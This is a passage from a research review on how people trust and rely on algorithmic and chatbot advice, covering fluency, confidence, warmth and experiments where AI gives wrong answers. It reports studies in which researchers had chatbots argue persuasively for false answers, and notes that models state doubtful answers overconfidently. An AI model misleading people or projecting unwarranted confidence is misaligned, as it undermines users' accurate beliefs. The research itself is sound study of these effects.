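People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In most of Dietvorst's studies, people chose between the model's judgment and their own, and people also overrate their own judgment compared with that of human advisers. Logg and colleagues tested this with 403 people, who ranked an American state by its number of airline passengers. Participants preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate than when it was a stranger's. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave less weight to algorithmic advice than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

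Whether people prefer advice from a person or an algorithm depends partly on who the person is. Some studies that found a preference for humans compared a computer with a doctor, and it isn't clear how much weight one doctor's opinion deserves. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), students trying to detect AI-written passages in news articles relied more on both ChatGPT and expert linguists than on their peers.

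People's preferences between human and algorithmic advice also depend on the task. In earlier work that Logg and colleagues review, people preferred friends to recommendation software for books, films and jokes. Friends may be better judges of these, so the preference isn't necessarily a bias. In the doctor study, participants only imagined being patients. In a 2024 preprint, Logg and Schlund propose that the difference between hypothetical and real judgments reconciles the two literatures.

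Dietvorst's participants had to use the model for all ten predictions or for none, while Logg's could move their estimates part of the way toward the advice. In a follow-up study, Dietvorst found that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbot users can nearly always do this by editing an answer or using only part of it.

### What the pooled studies show

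Jackson Lu of MIT and seven co-authors tested a rule, described in MIT's *How we really judge AI*, that people prefer AI to humans only if they think that AI is more capable and that the decision doesn't need to take account of them personally. According to MIT Sloan, the team pooled more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants and found results consistent with the rule. People tended to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or the period of a painting, for example. The evidence is somewhat indirect, because coders rated each task for AI's perceived capability and the need for personalisation after the original experiments were over. But the rule suggests that people will readily accept an AI's answer to a plain factual question, such as when a ballot is due.

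Two other meta-analyses from 2025 still found a slight average preference against AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found an average difference of −0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a random person responding to AI would be less favourable than a random person responding to the alternative about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Zehnle and colleagues add that this resistance depends strongly on context, is changing rapidly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 results from over 119,000 people and also found a small but decreasing reluctance to accept AI. Results from ten years ago may therefore exaggerate how much people resist AI now.

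These averages combine many kinds of preference and acceptance. They don't measure whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, which matters more directly for how well people and AI perform together. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that measured this joint performance. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared in decision-making tasks and when the AI alone outperformed the person.

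A person can easily make a good AI's results worse by overruling it. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A person who rejects 3 of the right answers and 2 of the wrong ones ends with 89. She improves on the AI only if she rejects more wrong answers than right ones. If the AI gets 99 right, there is only one error to catch, so rejecting two right answers leaves her with a lower score than accepting everything.

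*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) disputes the pessimistic reading and attributes the average result to a lack of attention to how people learn. If most experiments give participants little chance to discover where the AI goes wrong, the pooled result may underestimate what experienced users can do. That is plausible for work where people soon see their mistakes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, suggest changing the procedure instead. They argue that people often ignore accurate advice and rely too much on inaccurate advice, and they find that combining independent judgments from the person and the AI gives more accurate results. This requires someone who can make a judgment of their own, such as a radiologist, and would do little for someone who asks because she doesn't know the answer.

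### What carries over to chatbots

Many chatbot users have no first estimate of their own. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) studied this situation by asking people questions such as how many calories an orange contains. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* reports that people who saw others' estimates before forming their own made better use of them than people who already had an opinion. People with no opinion to defend don't discount advice that conflicts with it. This helps them when the advice is good, but gives them one less reason to reject it when it is wrong. The typical weight of 0.3 therefore probably underestimates how much people rely on a chatbot when they ask about something new to them.

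People are also likely to be worse at judging a chatbot without feedback than at judging the advisers in Pescetelli and Yeung's task, where participants were right 70 percent of the time on their own. A person who is only guessing between two answers has a 50 percent chance of agreeing with an adviser, however good the adviser is, so she learns nothing about a chatbot by comparing its answers with hers. If she does know something, she may have learned it from the same outdated pages as the chatbot, which then resembles the adviser who repeated people's errors. When Jones and colleagues tested conversations with chatbots, participants came to rely more on helpful chatbots than on unhelpful ones only if they got feedback.

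Algorithm aversion, too, depends on seeing errors. In Dietvorst's experiments, participants who watched the model saw the true result after every forecast, so they couldn't miss its mistakes. Chatbot users seldom get this information, so many of them are in the position of the participants who had never watched the model, most of whom chose to use it. An occasional obvious error may still put someone off using a chatbot at all, even for questions it answers well.

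These experiments differ from chatbot use most in the kind of advice given. In nearly all of them, the adviser gave a number or picked one of two options, adding at most a few words such as "I'm sure". Those words alone made people shift their answers further toward the advice. Chatbots give reasons and answer objections. Jones and colleagues point out that conversation could help or hinder people in deciding what to rely on, because it offers more evidence about an adviser's competence but also more means of persuasion.

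If people discount advice partly because they can't see the adviser's reasons, they should give more weight to a chatbot that explains its advice. The partners in Conlon's experiment could talk freely and still undervalued each other's information, so conversation alone may not have much effect. But people may find an argument more convincing when it comes from a machine. In one of the few early experiments where advice came with an argument, Dijkstra and colleagues (1998) gave people logic problems and found that they agreed more with the same argument when they thought it came from an expert system rather than a person.

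## Experiments on fluency, confidence and tone

Besides giving reasons, chatbots write grammatical, well-organised and often friendly paragraphs. Psychologists knew long before chatbots existed that such features can make a statement more believable without making it more likely to be true.

### Ease and repetition

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". Some were in colours that were easy to read against a white background, and others were in colours that were hard to read. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the others at about chance level. The colour of a statement is irrelevant to whether it is true, so people seem to have taken ease of reading as a sign of truth. This ease, which psychologists call processing fluency, can also come from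 simple words, good organisation or having encountered the statement before.

The evidence is strongest for repetition. Alice Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies in *The Truth About the Truth* (2010) and found that people rated repeated statements as truer by about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, depending on the method of comparison. This may partly explain why someone who vaguely remembers Arizona's old ballot deadline would be reassured when a chatbot wrongly gives that date.

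Clear print has a less dependable effect. In *Discrepant Fluency Increases Subjective Truth* (2008), Jochim Hansen, Dechêne and Michaela Wänke found that easily read statements seemed truer mainly when they followed harder ones. In a related study, Adam Alter and colleagues reported in 2007 that a hard-to-read font made 40 students more careful with trick questions. Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled 17 studies of this effect in 2015, with over 7,000 participants, and found no benefit.

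If ease of reading affects trust mainly when people compare an easy text with a harder one, it may not matter much within a chatbot conversation, where every answer reads equally well. It could matter more when a voter compares the chatbot's simple sentence about ballots with a county web page that is correct but written in legal language that is harder to read.

### Confident speakers

People also tend to believe speakers who sound sure, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested it with imaginary court testimony in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007). Participants found confident witnesses more credible until they learned that a witness had got something wrong. A witness who had been sure of the mistaken detail then lost more credibility than one who had been unsure, and could end up less credible. In their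 2008 study with two opposing witnesses to a car accident, people favoured the witness who had been sure when she was right and unsure when she was wrong. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed.

People can mark down a confident adviser for errors only if they find out about them. In *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013), Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun found that participants gave confident but inaccurate advisers low credibility ratings when they could see how accurate the advisers had been. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying a confident adviser's accuracy record. Chatbot users seldom have such a record to look at, and they may see less need for one when the answers sound confident.

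### When ease and confidence are good clues

It makes some sense to use these clues with people, because someone who knows a subject usually finds it easier to explain, and someone who is guessing often hesitates. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), Christian Unkelbach tested whether people learn from experience to link ease of reading with truth. He gave participants a training session in which the easily read statements were usually false, and afterwards they tended to judge such statements false.

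A clue multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the share of right answers that have it, divided by the share of wrong answers that have it. Suppose a colleague is right 80 percent of the time, so the odds are 4 to 1. She sounds sure in 80 percent of her right answers and 40 percent of her wrong ones. The ratio is 2, so when she sounds sure the odds rise to 8 to 1, or 89 percent. Suppose a chatbot is also right 80 percent of the time but sounds sure in 95 percent of both its right and its wrong answers. The ratio is 1, so its confident tone doesn't change the odds. A reader who treats its tone like the colleague's will give nearly every answer an 89 percent chance of being right, which is nine points too high, and will be no better at picking out the errors.

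### How sure readers are of a chatbot's answers

Steyvers and colleagues measured this with 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Some got multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, an older Google model. Others got trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o.

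For the exam questions, the researchers measured the model's own confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' usual style. The table compares readers' confidence with the models' own confidence. Its "matched wording" rows come from a second experiment.

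| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error: readers, usual explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error: readers, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| AUC: model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC: readers, usual explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC: readers, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With the usual explanations, readers did only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. When comparing a right answer with a wrong one, they were more confident in the right one about 59–60% of the time, while the models' own probabilities were higher for the right one 75–78% of the time. Readers were also badly calibrated on the exam questions, mostly because they were too confident. The calibration gap was small for GPT-4o mini.

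The calibration figures partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent of them right. GPT-4o mini had got 85 percent right on the larger set of trivia questions these were drawn from. A reader who expected it to be right about 80 percent of the time would therefore look overconfident in the experiment but would have been nearly correct about the larger set. People's poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is harder to attribute to the choice of questions. Even people who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50 percent were not detectably better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it.

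In the second experiment, another 179 people saw answers in nine versions. The model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and gave a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Readers were most confident in answers with "sure" and least confident in those with "not sure". They were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none.

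Longer explanations didn't help readers find the errors. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test favoured no real difference. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a clue to accuracy.

In the exam part of both experiments, participants chose their own answer after reading the AI's, and 82 percent of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the AI was right on 39 percent of those questions. In the cases where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved, as the table shows. Their answers were no more accurate, however, because readers who rightly doubted the AI had no better answer to give.

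Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write so firmly about doubtful answers. People who rate answers during training tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, and developers adjust the models to produce what raters prefer. Also, once a model has written an answer, the most probable text to follow may be text that supports it.

All three models are long out of date. Newer ones get far more of these questions right, which should reduce the overconfidence that comes from assuming a chatbot is usually correct. Higher accuracy wouldn't by itself help readers find the remaining errors. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) builds on this work with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. It examines whether the explanation given with a false answer helps people catch the error or makes them more likely to accept it. It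 cites an earlier finding that people trusted unfaithful explanations, which don't reflect how the model reached its answer, as much as faithful ones when they saw each kind separately.

### Detail and plain statement

Readers in those experiments had no stated opinion for the AI to change. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) first asked 304 Americans to move a slider from 0 to 100 to show how far they believed a factual claim or agreed with a controversial opinion. They couldn't leave it at 50. Participants then read an AI's response and moved the slider again.

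The responses came in six versions, combining two levels of detail with three tones. Those with little detail had one source and one fact, while the detailed ones had at least two sources, two facts and two statistics. The hedged tone used phrases such as "I'm not sure", and the emphatic tone used phrases such as "undoubtedly". The middle tone, which Wu and colleagues call medium confidence, was a plain statement with neither kind of phrase.

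Detail more than doubled the odds that a participant would change sides, and so did a plain tone compared with a hedged one. An emphatic tone had no significant effect on whether participants changed sides, but it did affect how far they moved the slider. On average, they moved it 10.6 points towards the AI's view after a hedged response, 15.6 after a plain one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. Participants rated the influence of the plain and emphatic responses about equally, at 62 or 63 points out of 100.

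The AI was always right on factual claims, though participants didn't know this, so believing it made them more accurate. The share on the correct side rose from 63 to 80 percent. The experiment didn't test whether a plain, detailed answer would have been equally persuasive if it had been false. It did show a drawback to hedging correct answers. Participants moved away from the AI's view 23 percent of the time after hedged responses, compared with about 18 percent after plain or emphatic ones. Some of this was misunderstanding, since participants misread which side the AI was on in nearly a tenth of all cases.

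### Whether more confidence always brings more belief

Steyvers and colleagues found that readers' confidence rose with each step up in the confidence of the wording, but Wu and colleagues found that a plain statement worked better than a more confident one. A third set of experiments, reported in *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), seems at first to support Steyvers's simpler pattern. People played a trivia game with an AI agent, seeing a question and the opening words of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer. They could rely on the agent, which won or lost them a point, or say they would look the answer up later, which scored nothing.

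In the geography round, players relied on 95 percent of the replies that expressed certainty, about half of those that expressed moderate confidence ("I believe it's...") and 10 percent of those that expressed doubt. These differences are probably larger than they would be in ordinary use, because players had little except the opening words to judge the replies by.

Players also responded differently to the same phrases depending on how confident the agent usually was. One agent was always certain or moderately confident, and another was always moderately confident or doubtful. Players relied on the moderate phrases about five percentage points more often from the doubtful agent. That seems sensible, since "I'm pretty sure" is a stronger statement from someone who seldom says it. But players also thought the doubtful agent was less competent, and only 40 percent wanted to work with it again,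 compared with 74 percent for the confident one, so a company that made its chatbot hedge more might lose users.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments define "medium" differently. Steyvers and colleagues used "I am somewhat sure", a mild hedge, while Wu and colleagues used a plain statement. Zhou and colleagues left plain statements out of their game because people in earlier work had hardly ever overridden them. So hedging lowered belief in all three sets of experiments, and the results differ only on whether adding "undoubtedly" to a plain statement raises belief further.

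The evidence that a plain tone is more persuasive than an emphatic one is weak. Wu and colleagues compared each with a hedged tone but report no direct test between the two. A rough calculation from their published figures puts the advantage of plain responses in moving the slider at about two standard errors, which is borderline. Still, emphasis could plausibly work worst on people who had already taken the other side, because they have a reason to wonder why the AI is so sure. Most readers in the exam experiments had no such reason.

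In the court studies, confidence could also backfire badly once people learned of an error. Wu and colleagues gave participants no feedback, so this couldn't happen in their experiment, and it seldom happens when people ask a chatbot about a bridge or a ballot. Wu and colleagues also noticed that their language model left out hedges unless they asked for them. If other chatbots do the same, they already write by default in the style that changed participants' minds most.

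### Politeness and warmth

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025) also tested greetings in *REL-A.I*, which covers nine studies with 450 participants. According to the abstract of the published version, polite openings such as "I'm happy to help!" make people see a model as more competent and rely on it 30 percent more.

The 2024 version gives a much smaller figure. In its experiment, 50 people played with two agents that were identical except that one began half its replies with a greeting. The greetings made the agent seem 33 percent warmer and 8 percent more competent, but raised reliance by only 1.7 percent on average. The 30 percent in that version is a difference between groups of players. Those who thought the polite agent more competent relied on it more. The greeting may not have caused that difference, since some players may have liked the agent more than others did. Unless the later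 studies found a much larger effect, a greeting alone probably does little to raise reliance.

*The Decision to Verify* reports an experiment on an even friendlier tone. In it, 199 people answered six hard factual questions with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which was right on three of them. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, and the chatbot answered the *Anopheles* mosquito instead of the Champawat tigress. Half the participants got neutral answers, and the other half got the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" Participants could also search the web or use other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

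When the chatbot was wrong, participants were more likely to agree with the warm version than with the neutral one. The estimated effect is 0.72 on the log-odds scale, which would raise a 50 percent chance of accepting a wrong answer to 67 percent. The researchers treat this as a sign that warmth increases overreliance. But the estimate for right answers was almost the same (0.66) and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057, against 0.030 for wrong answers). It seems more likely that warmth made people a little more agreeable in general. That would both increase overreliance and reduce underreliance, and the experiment found no significant effect of warmth on how many questions people got right.

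Warmth didn't detectably change whether people checked the answers, either. Checking depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants visited a page that wasn't an AI tool for every one of the six questions, and 63 never visited one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. The comparison may understate the effect of warmth, because participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth on average, compared with 5.7 for the friendly one.

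In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) studied the effect of conversational style on 477 people who believed they were testing a new health assistant. Each person sent one prompt and got a false answer written in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People who got the more conversational version found the information more credible. Liao and Sundar attribute this to what they call the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. A conversational reply made this belief less likely to come to mind.

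They also gave participants different ways to check the answer. Some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a verification button before going on, some could click it if they wished, and the rest had no such option. The icon alone didn't reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it. They may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the group that had to click gives better evidence that checking itself reduced trust.

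Since every answer in this experiment was false, any increase in trust was a mistake. If a conversational style also makes people trust true answers more, as warmth seems to, it would help people using an accurate chatbot. Participants only rated how credible the information was, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would act on it, for example by replacing chemotherapy with ginger.

### Text that has passed between AI systems

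Readers increasingly get text that one AI system has summarised from another's output. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used a version of the telephone game to test what happens to such text. They gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash a text and told it to pass on the important parts to another AI. They then gave the result to a fresh copy of the model, and continued until the chain reached 100 steps. They ran each chain 100 times.

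One text was an invented 195-word news story about a city renovating its libraries. The researchers tracked 26 facts and qualifications in the story, of which about 9 remained on average, and the story shrank to about 50 words. The city's name always remained. Hedges disappeared fastest, half of them within a single step, and most quotations and percentages disappeared soon after. For example, a councilman's warning that the budget was likely to increase could lose the word "likely" or be dropped entirely.

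Another test used ten short texts that made the same claims about artificial sweeteners with very different degrees of certainty. On a scale from 0 (very hedged) to 10 (absolutely certain), their initial scores ranged from 2.4 to 7.2. After 100 steps, all ten scored close to 4.4. The chains had toned down the overconfident texts and made the tentative ones firmer, so a reader could no longer tell from the wording which claims had started out as speculation.

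People who read the final texts rated them as more credible and polished than people who read the originals did, but remembered the facts less well. Few real texts go through 100 AI systems, but most of the loss in the news story happened within the first 20 steps, and hedges began to disappear immediately, so even one or two summaries could remove the words that show readers where to be careful.

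### Which features the experiments separate

Length, detail, confidence and warmth often go together in a chatbot's answer, so an experiment that changes several of them at once can't show which one readers responded to.

| Feature | How researchers varied it | What else changed | Effect on readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Colour of the print (Reber and Schwarz) | Nothing | Clear statements seemed truer |
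| Length | Long, short or no explanation (Steyvers and colleagues) | Reasons given | More confidence, no better discrimination |
| Detail | Number of sources, facts and statistics (Wu and colleagues) | Length | More changes of mind |
| Confidence | "Sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", without an explanation (Steyvers and colleagues) | Nothing | Hedging lowered confidence |
| Warmth | Greetings (Zhou and colleagues) | A few extra words | Very slightly more reliance |
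| Warmth | Same answers in a friendlier style (*The Decision to Verify*) | Some extra words | More agreement with wrong answers |

Of fluency, confidence and tone, confidence is the best isolated, because the versions without an explanation differed by only a word or two. In versions with longer explanations, confidence is hard to separate from content. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to explain why it was unsure of a correct answer about colliding carts, it produced a bad physics argument against that answer, and the short version of the explanation ended by endorsing a different answer. Readers who lost confidence in the correct answer may have been responding to the argument.

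Fluency is the feature people mention most, but it is the least studied in these AI experiments. None of them compared smooth and clumsy versions of the same chatbot answer. Ghafouri and Ferrara's readers found some texts more polished, but those texts had also lost facts, hedges and points of view. The news story, at least, had also become much shorter, so length can't explain why readers found the final version more credible.

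Length and detail are also hard to separate, because a response with more sources and statistics is nearly always longer. The difference matters because detail can be a good reason to believe an answer. Unlike padding, a named source or a precise figure gives the reader something to look up. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the detailed answers to factual questions were all correct, so participants were right to find them persuasive. But a language model can also add sources and statistics to a false answer, which will seem just as detailed to a reader who doesn't look them up.

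## Experiments in which the AI is wrong

In 2026, three research teams studied how people respond to a chatbot's false answers. To get false answers, they either told the chatbot to argue for them or chose questions it couldn't answer. Participants could read the chatbot's explanations, and in most of the experiments they could also decide when to consult it or argue with it. The experiments are therefore closer to ordinary chatbot use than most earlier research on advice.

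### Learning that an adviser is bad

Jones and colleagues wrote 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. One was about which way a helium balloon in a car moves when the car accelerates forwards (it also moves forwards). Ninety students got 47 percent of the questions right, no better than guessing.

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence. Each student then discussed five of the questions by text message with an "advisor" and answered them again. The advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers had told it which answers to argue for and that it could lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time (the helpful version), half the time (mixed) or never (unhelpful). After each conversation, the student saw the correct answer.

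In the fifth conversation, all three versions of the adviser argued against the student's original answer on a question the student had been very unsure about. Students switched to the adviser's answer 95 percent of the time if the adviser had been helpful until then, 80 percent if it had been mixed and 61 percent if it had been unhelpful. The researchers estimated that about 40 percent of students this unsure would have switched by chance, so the adviser still had some influence after four errors in a row, though much less than if it had been helpful.

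Jones and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. The three versions persuaded them 90, 88 and 89 percent of the time, so an adviser that had been wrong in every conversation was about as persuasive as one that had always been right.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or no feedback, which ruled out the possibility that the results came from differences between the people in each group, as they might have earlier. It also made persuasion harder by having the adviser argue for the wrong answer to a fifth question that the student had answered correctly with great confidence (95 percent on average). With feedback, the helpful version of the adviser still talked 67 percent of students out of a correct answer, compared with 21 percent for the unhelpful one. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent,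 a difference that could easily be chance.

The table shows how often people's answers matched the adviser's at the end of the fifth conversation. It includes comparisons with one-sentence hints and human advisers, both described below.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chatbot, unsure students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: chatbot, unsure students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
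| 3: chatbot, confident and correct students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: chatbot, confident and correct students | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-sentence hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-sentence hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: chatbot, confident adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human, confident adults | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Students without feedback had very little evidence for judging the adviser. In the experiments with boxes of dots, volunteers could judge an adviser by how often she agreed with them. Jones and colleagues removed this clue by having every version of the adviser agree with the student in two of the first four conversations and disagree in the other two, so students without feedback could recognize a bad adviser only by the quality of its arguments.

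The students noticed bad arguments to some extent. In the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them in one of the first four conversations, they gave way to the helpful version 83 percent of the time and to the unhelpful version 53 percent. But those who had resisted false arguments were no more suspicious of the adviser in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough of their own answers to keep them, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

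Even students who knew the adviser was bad often followed its advice. In the first experiment, students rated the unhelpful version 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61 percent of them still did what it advised. They also couldn't tell whether the adviser was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose.

Whether this was foolish depends partly on what the students already believed about chatbots. A simple way to combine old and new experience is

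expected accuracy = (earlier right answers + new right answers) / (all earlier answers + all new answers)

A person who has no idea how accurate an adviser is can start with an imaginary record of one right answer out of two. After four errors, the expected accuracy is 1/6, and she should ignore the adviser or even do the opposite. If her experience of chatbots is instead equivalent to 18 right answers out of 20, four errors bring the record to 18 out of 24, or 75 percent. The students in the first experiment gave their final answers about a 60 percent chance of being right, on the researchers' scale. The odds in favour of the adviser's answer would then be (0.75/0.25) × (0.4/0.6), or 2 to 1, and switching would be reasonable. The 21 percent in the third experiment also fits this explanation, since students who were nearly certain had much less reason to switch.

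### Conversation, human advisers and the truth

Half the students in the third experiment had no conversation with the chatbot and saw only a sentence from "the LLM Assistant" saying that a particular answer was correct. Conversations persuaded students 42 percent of the time, and the one-sentence hints 17 percent of the time, so the chatbot's arguments added to its influence.

However, the arguments didn't clearly help students judge the adviser. When students got feedback, a good record made both hints and conversations more persuasive, and the two effects did not differ reliably on the researchers' main measure. Students seem to have learned how often the source was right, rather than developing a special trust by talking to it.

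In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online discussed questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, without being told which, and all got feedback. They ended up with their adviser's answer 83 percent of the time when the adviser was the chatbot and 65 percent when it was a human. These figures include conversations in which the two sides agreed from the start, but in first conversations where they disagreed, the chatbot still led by 83 to 50 percent. A perfect record, rather than a mixed one, made participants much more likely to end up with the chatbot's answer in the last conversation but made little difference for human advisers.

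This is weak evidence that people prefer advice from AI to advice from people. The human advisers were ordinary participants with no special knowledge, and a physics teacher might have done much better. Nearly half the time, they had to argue against their own initial answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the chatbot's. Even when arguing for the correct answer, they said something false in 35 percent of conversations ("Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall"), compared with about 5 percent for GPT-5. The experiment also did not vary what people were told about the adviser, as the studies of algorithm appreciation did, although 94 percent of those who talked to the chatbot guessed that it was an AI.

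The chatbot was somewhat more persuasive when it argued for the truth. In first conversations across all four experiments, before it had a track record, it won over 82 percent of people who disagreed with it when it was right and 60 percent when it was wrong. In the final conversations where the researchers had varied whether it was right, the figures were 81 and 78 percent. The difference seems to depend on how confident people were beforehand. The researchers estimated that arguing for the truth increased the chatbot's success rate by about 1 percentage point among people who were 50 percent confident and 17 points among people who were 90 percent confident.

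The advantage arose mostly because people who were confident and right were hard to mislead. It therefore gives little protection to someone who consults a chatbot because she doesn't know the answer. Confidence was also a poor sign of knowledge on these questions, since 45 percent of answers given with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. People who called themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting persuasion in those subjects, though people who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat better.

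### Cognitive surrender

The chatbot in those conversations pressed its answer, whereas participants in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) were free to ignore it. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered seven questions designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The correct answer is five cents, but the tempting one is ten.

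In the first experiment, 238 people had a chat window with GPT-4o beside each question, and 121 had no AI. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 93 percent of the time and wrong advice 80 percent.

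The table shows the percentage of questions people answered correctly in this experiment and in the third one, which added payment and feedback for some participants.

| | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42% | 68.5% | 31% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64% | 81% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave summarise the first row as a gain of 25 percentage points when the AI was right and a loss of 15 when it was wrong. People with access to the AI were also more confident (77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent without it), even though about half its answers were wrong.

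Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treat it as their own judgment. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but still thinks about the result, as when an accountant uses a calculator. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave propose that AI now works as a System 3 outside the brain, which can replace either of the others.

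The researchers also point out that the pattern persisted when they changed the conditions. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy, but people still followed most of the wrong advice they asked for. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42 percent of the wrong advice they asked for, compared with 20 percent among people who got neither payment nor feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become more selective and not just more suspicious. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

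Shaw and Nave argue that if people defer to the AI because they think it is usually right, feedback should weaken their deference. Feedback did weaken it considerably, so there is less need to explain the deference by a special state of surrender. The experiments also recorded only people's answers. Someone who considers a wrong explanation carefully and finds it convincing will give the same answer as someone who copies the AI's answer without reading the explanation.

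The 80 percent figure overstates how far the AI misled people, because the AI's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway. A rough correction is possible. Suppose that people who didn't open the chat did as well as they would have done without AI. The whole loss of 14.3 points (45.8 minus 31.5) must then come from the 52.8 percent of questions on which people did open it:

loss per consultation = 14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 points

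Out of every 100 times that people asked the AI and got a wrong answer, they followed it about 80 times, but it turned a correct answer into a wrong one only about 27 times. In most of the other cases, they would probably have been wrong anyway.

Shaw and Nave concede that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be optimal. Their own data support this more strongly than one might expect. People with access to an AI that was wrong half the time still got about 51 percent of the questions right, compared with 46 percent for people without it. If people behaved in the same way at other error rates, access would improve their accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 36 percent of the time:

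break-even accuracy = 14.3 / (14.3 + 25.2) ≈ 0.36

This is a low standard because the questions were tricky and people did badly on their own. It wouldn't apply to questions that people usually answer correctly. In a summary for managers, Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports Shaw and Nave's view that System 3 influences today's decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Seven trick questions are a narrow basis for such a broad claim.

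### Saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave counted answers as right or wrong, but a person who doesn't know something can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI makes people less likely to decline. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could leave any answer blank or write that they didn't know. Some could also consult an AI model called Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

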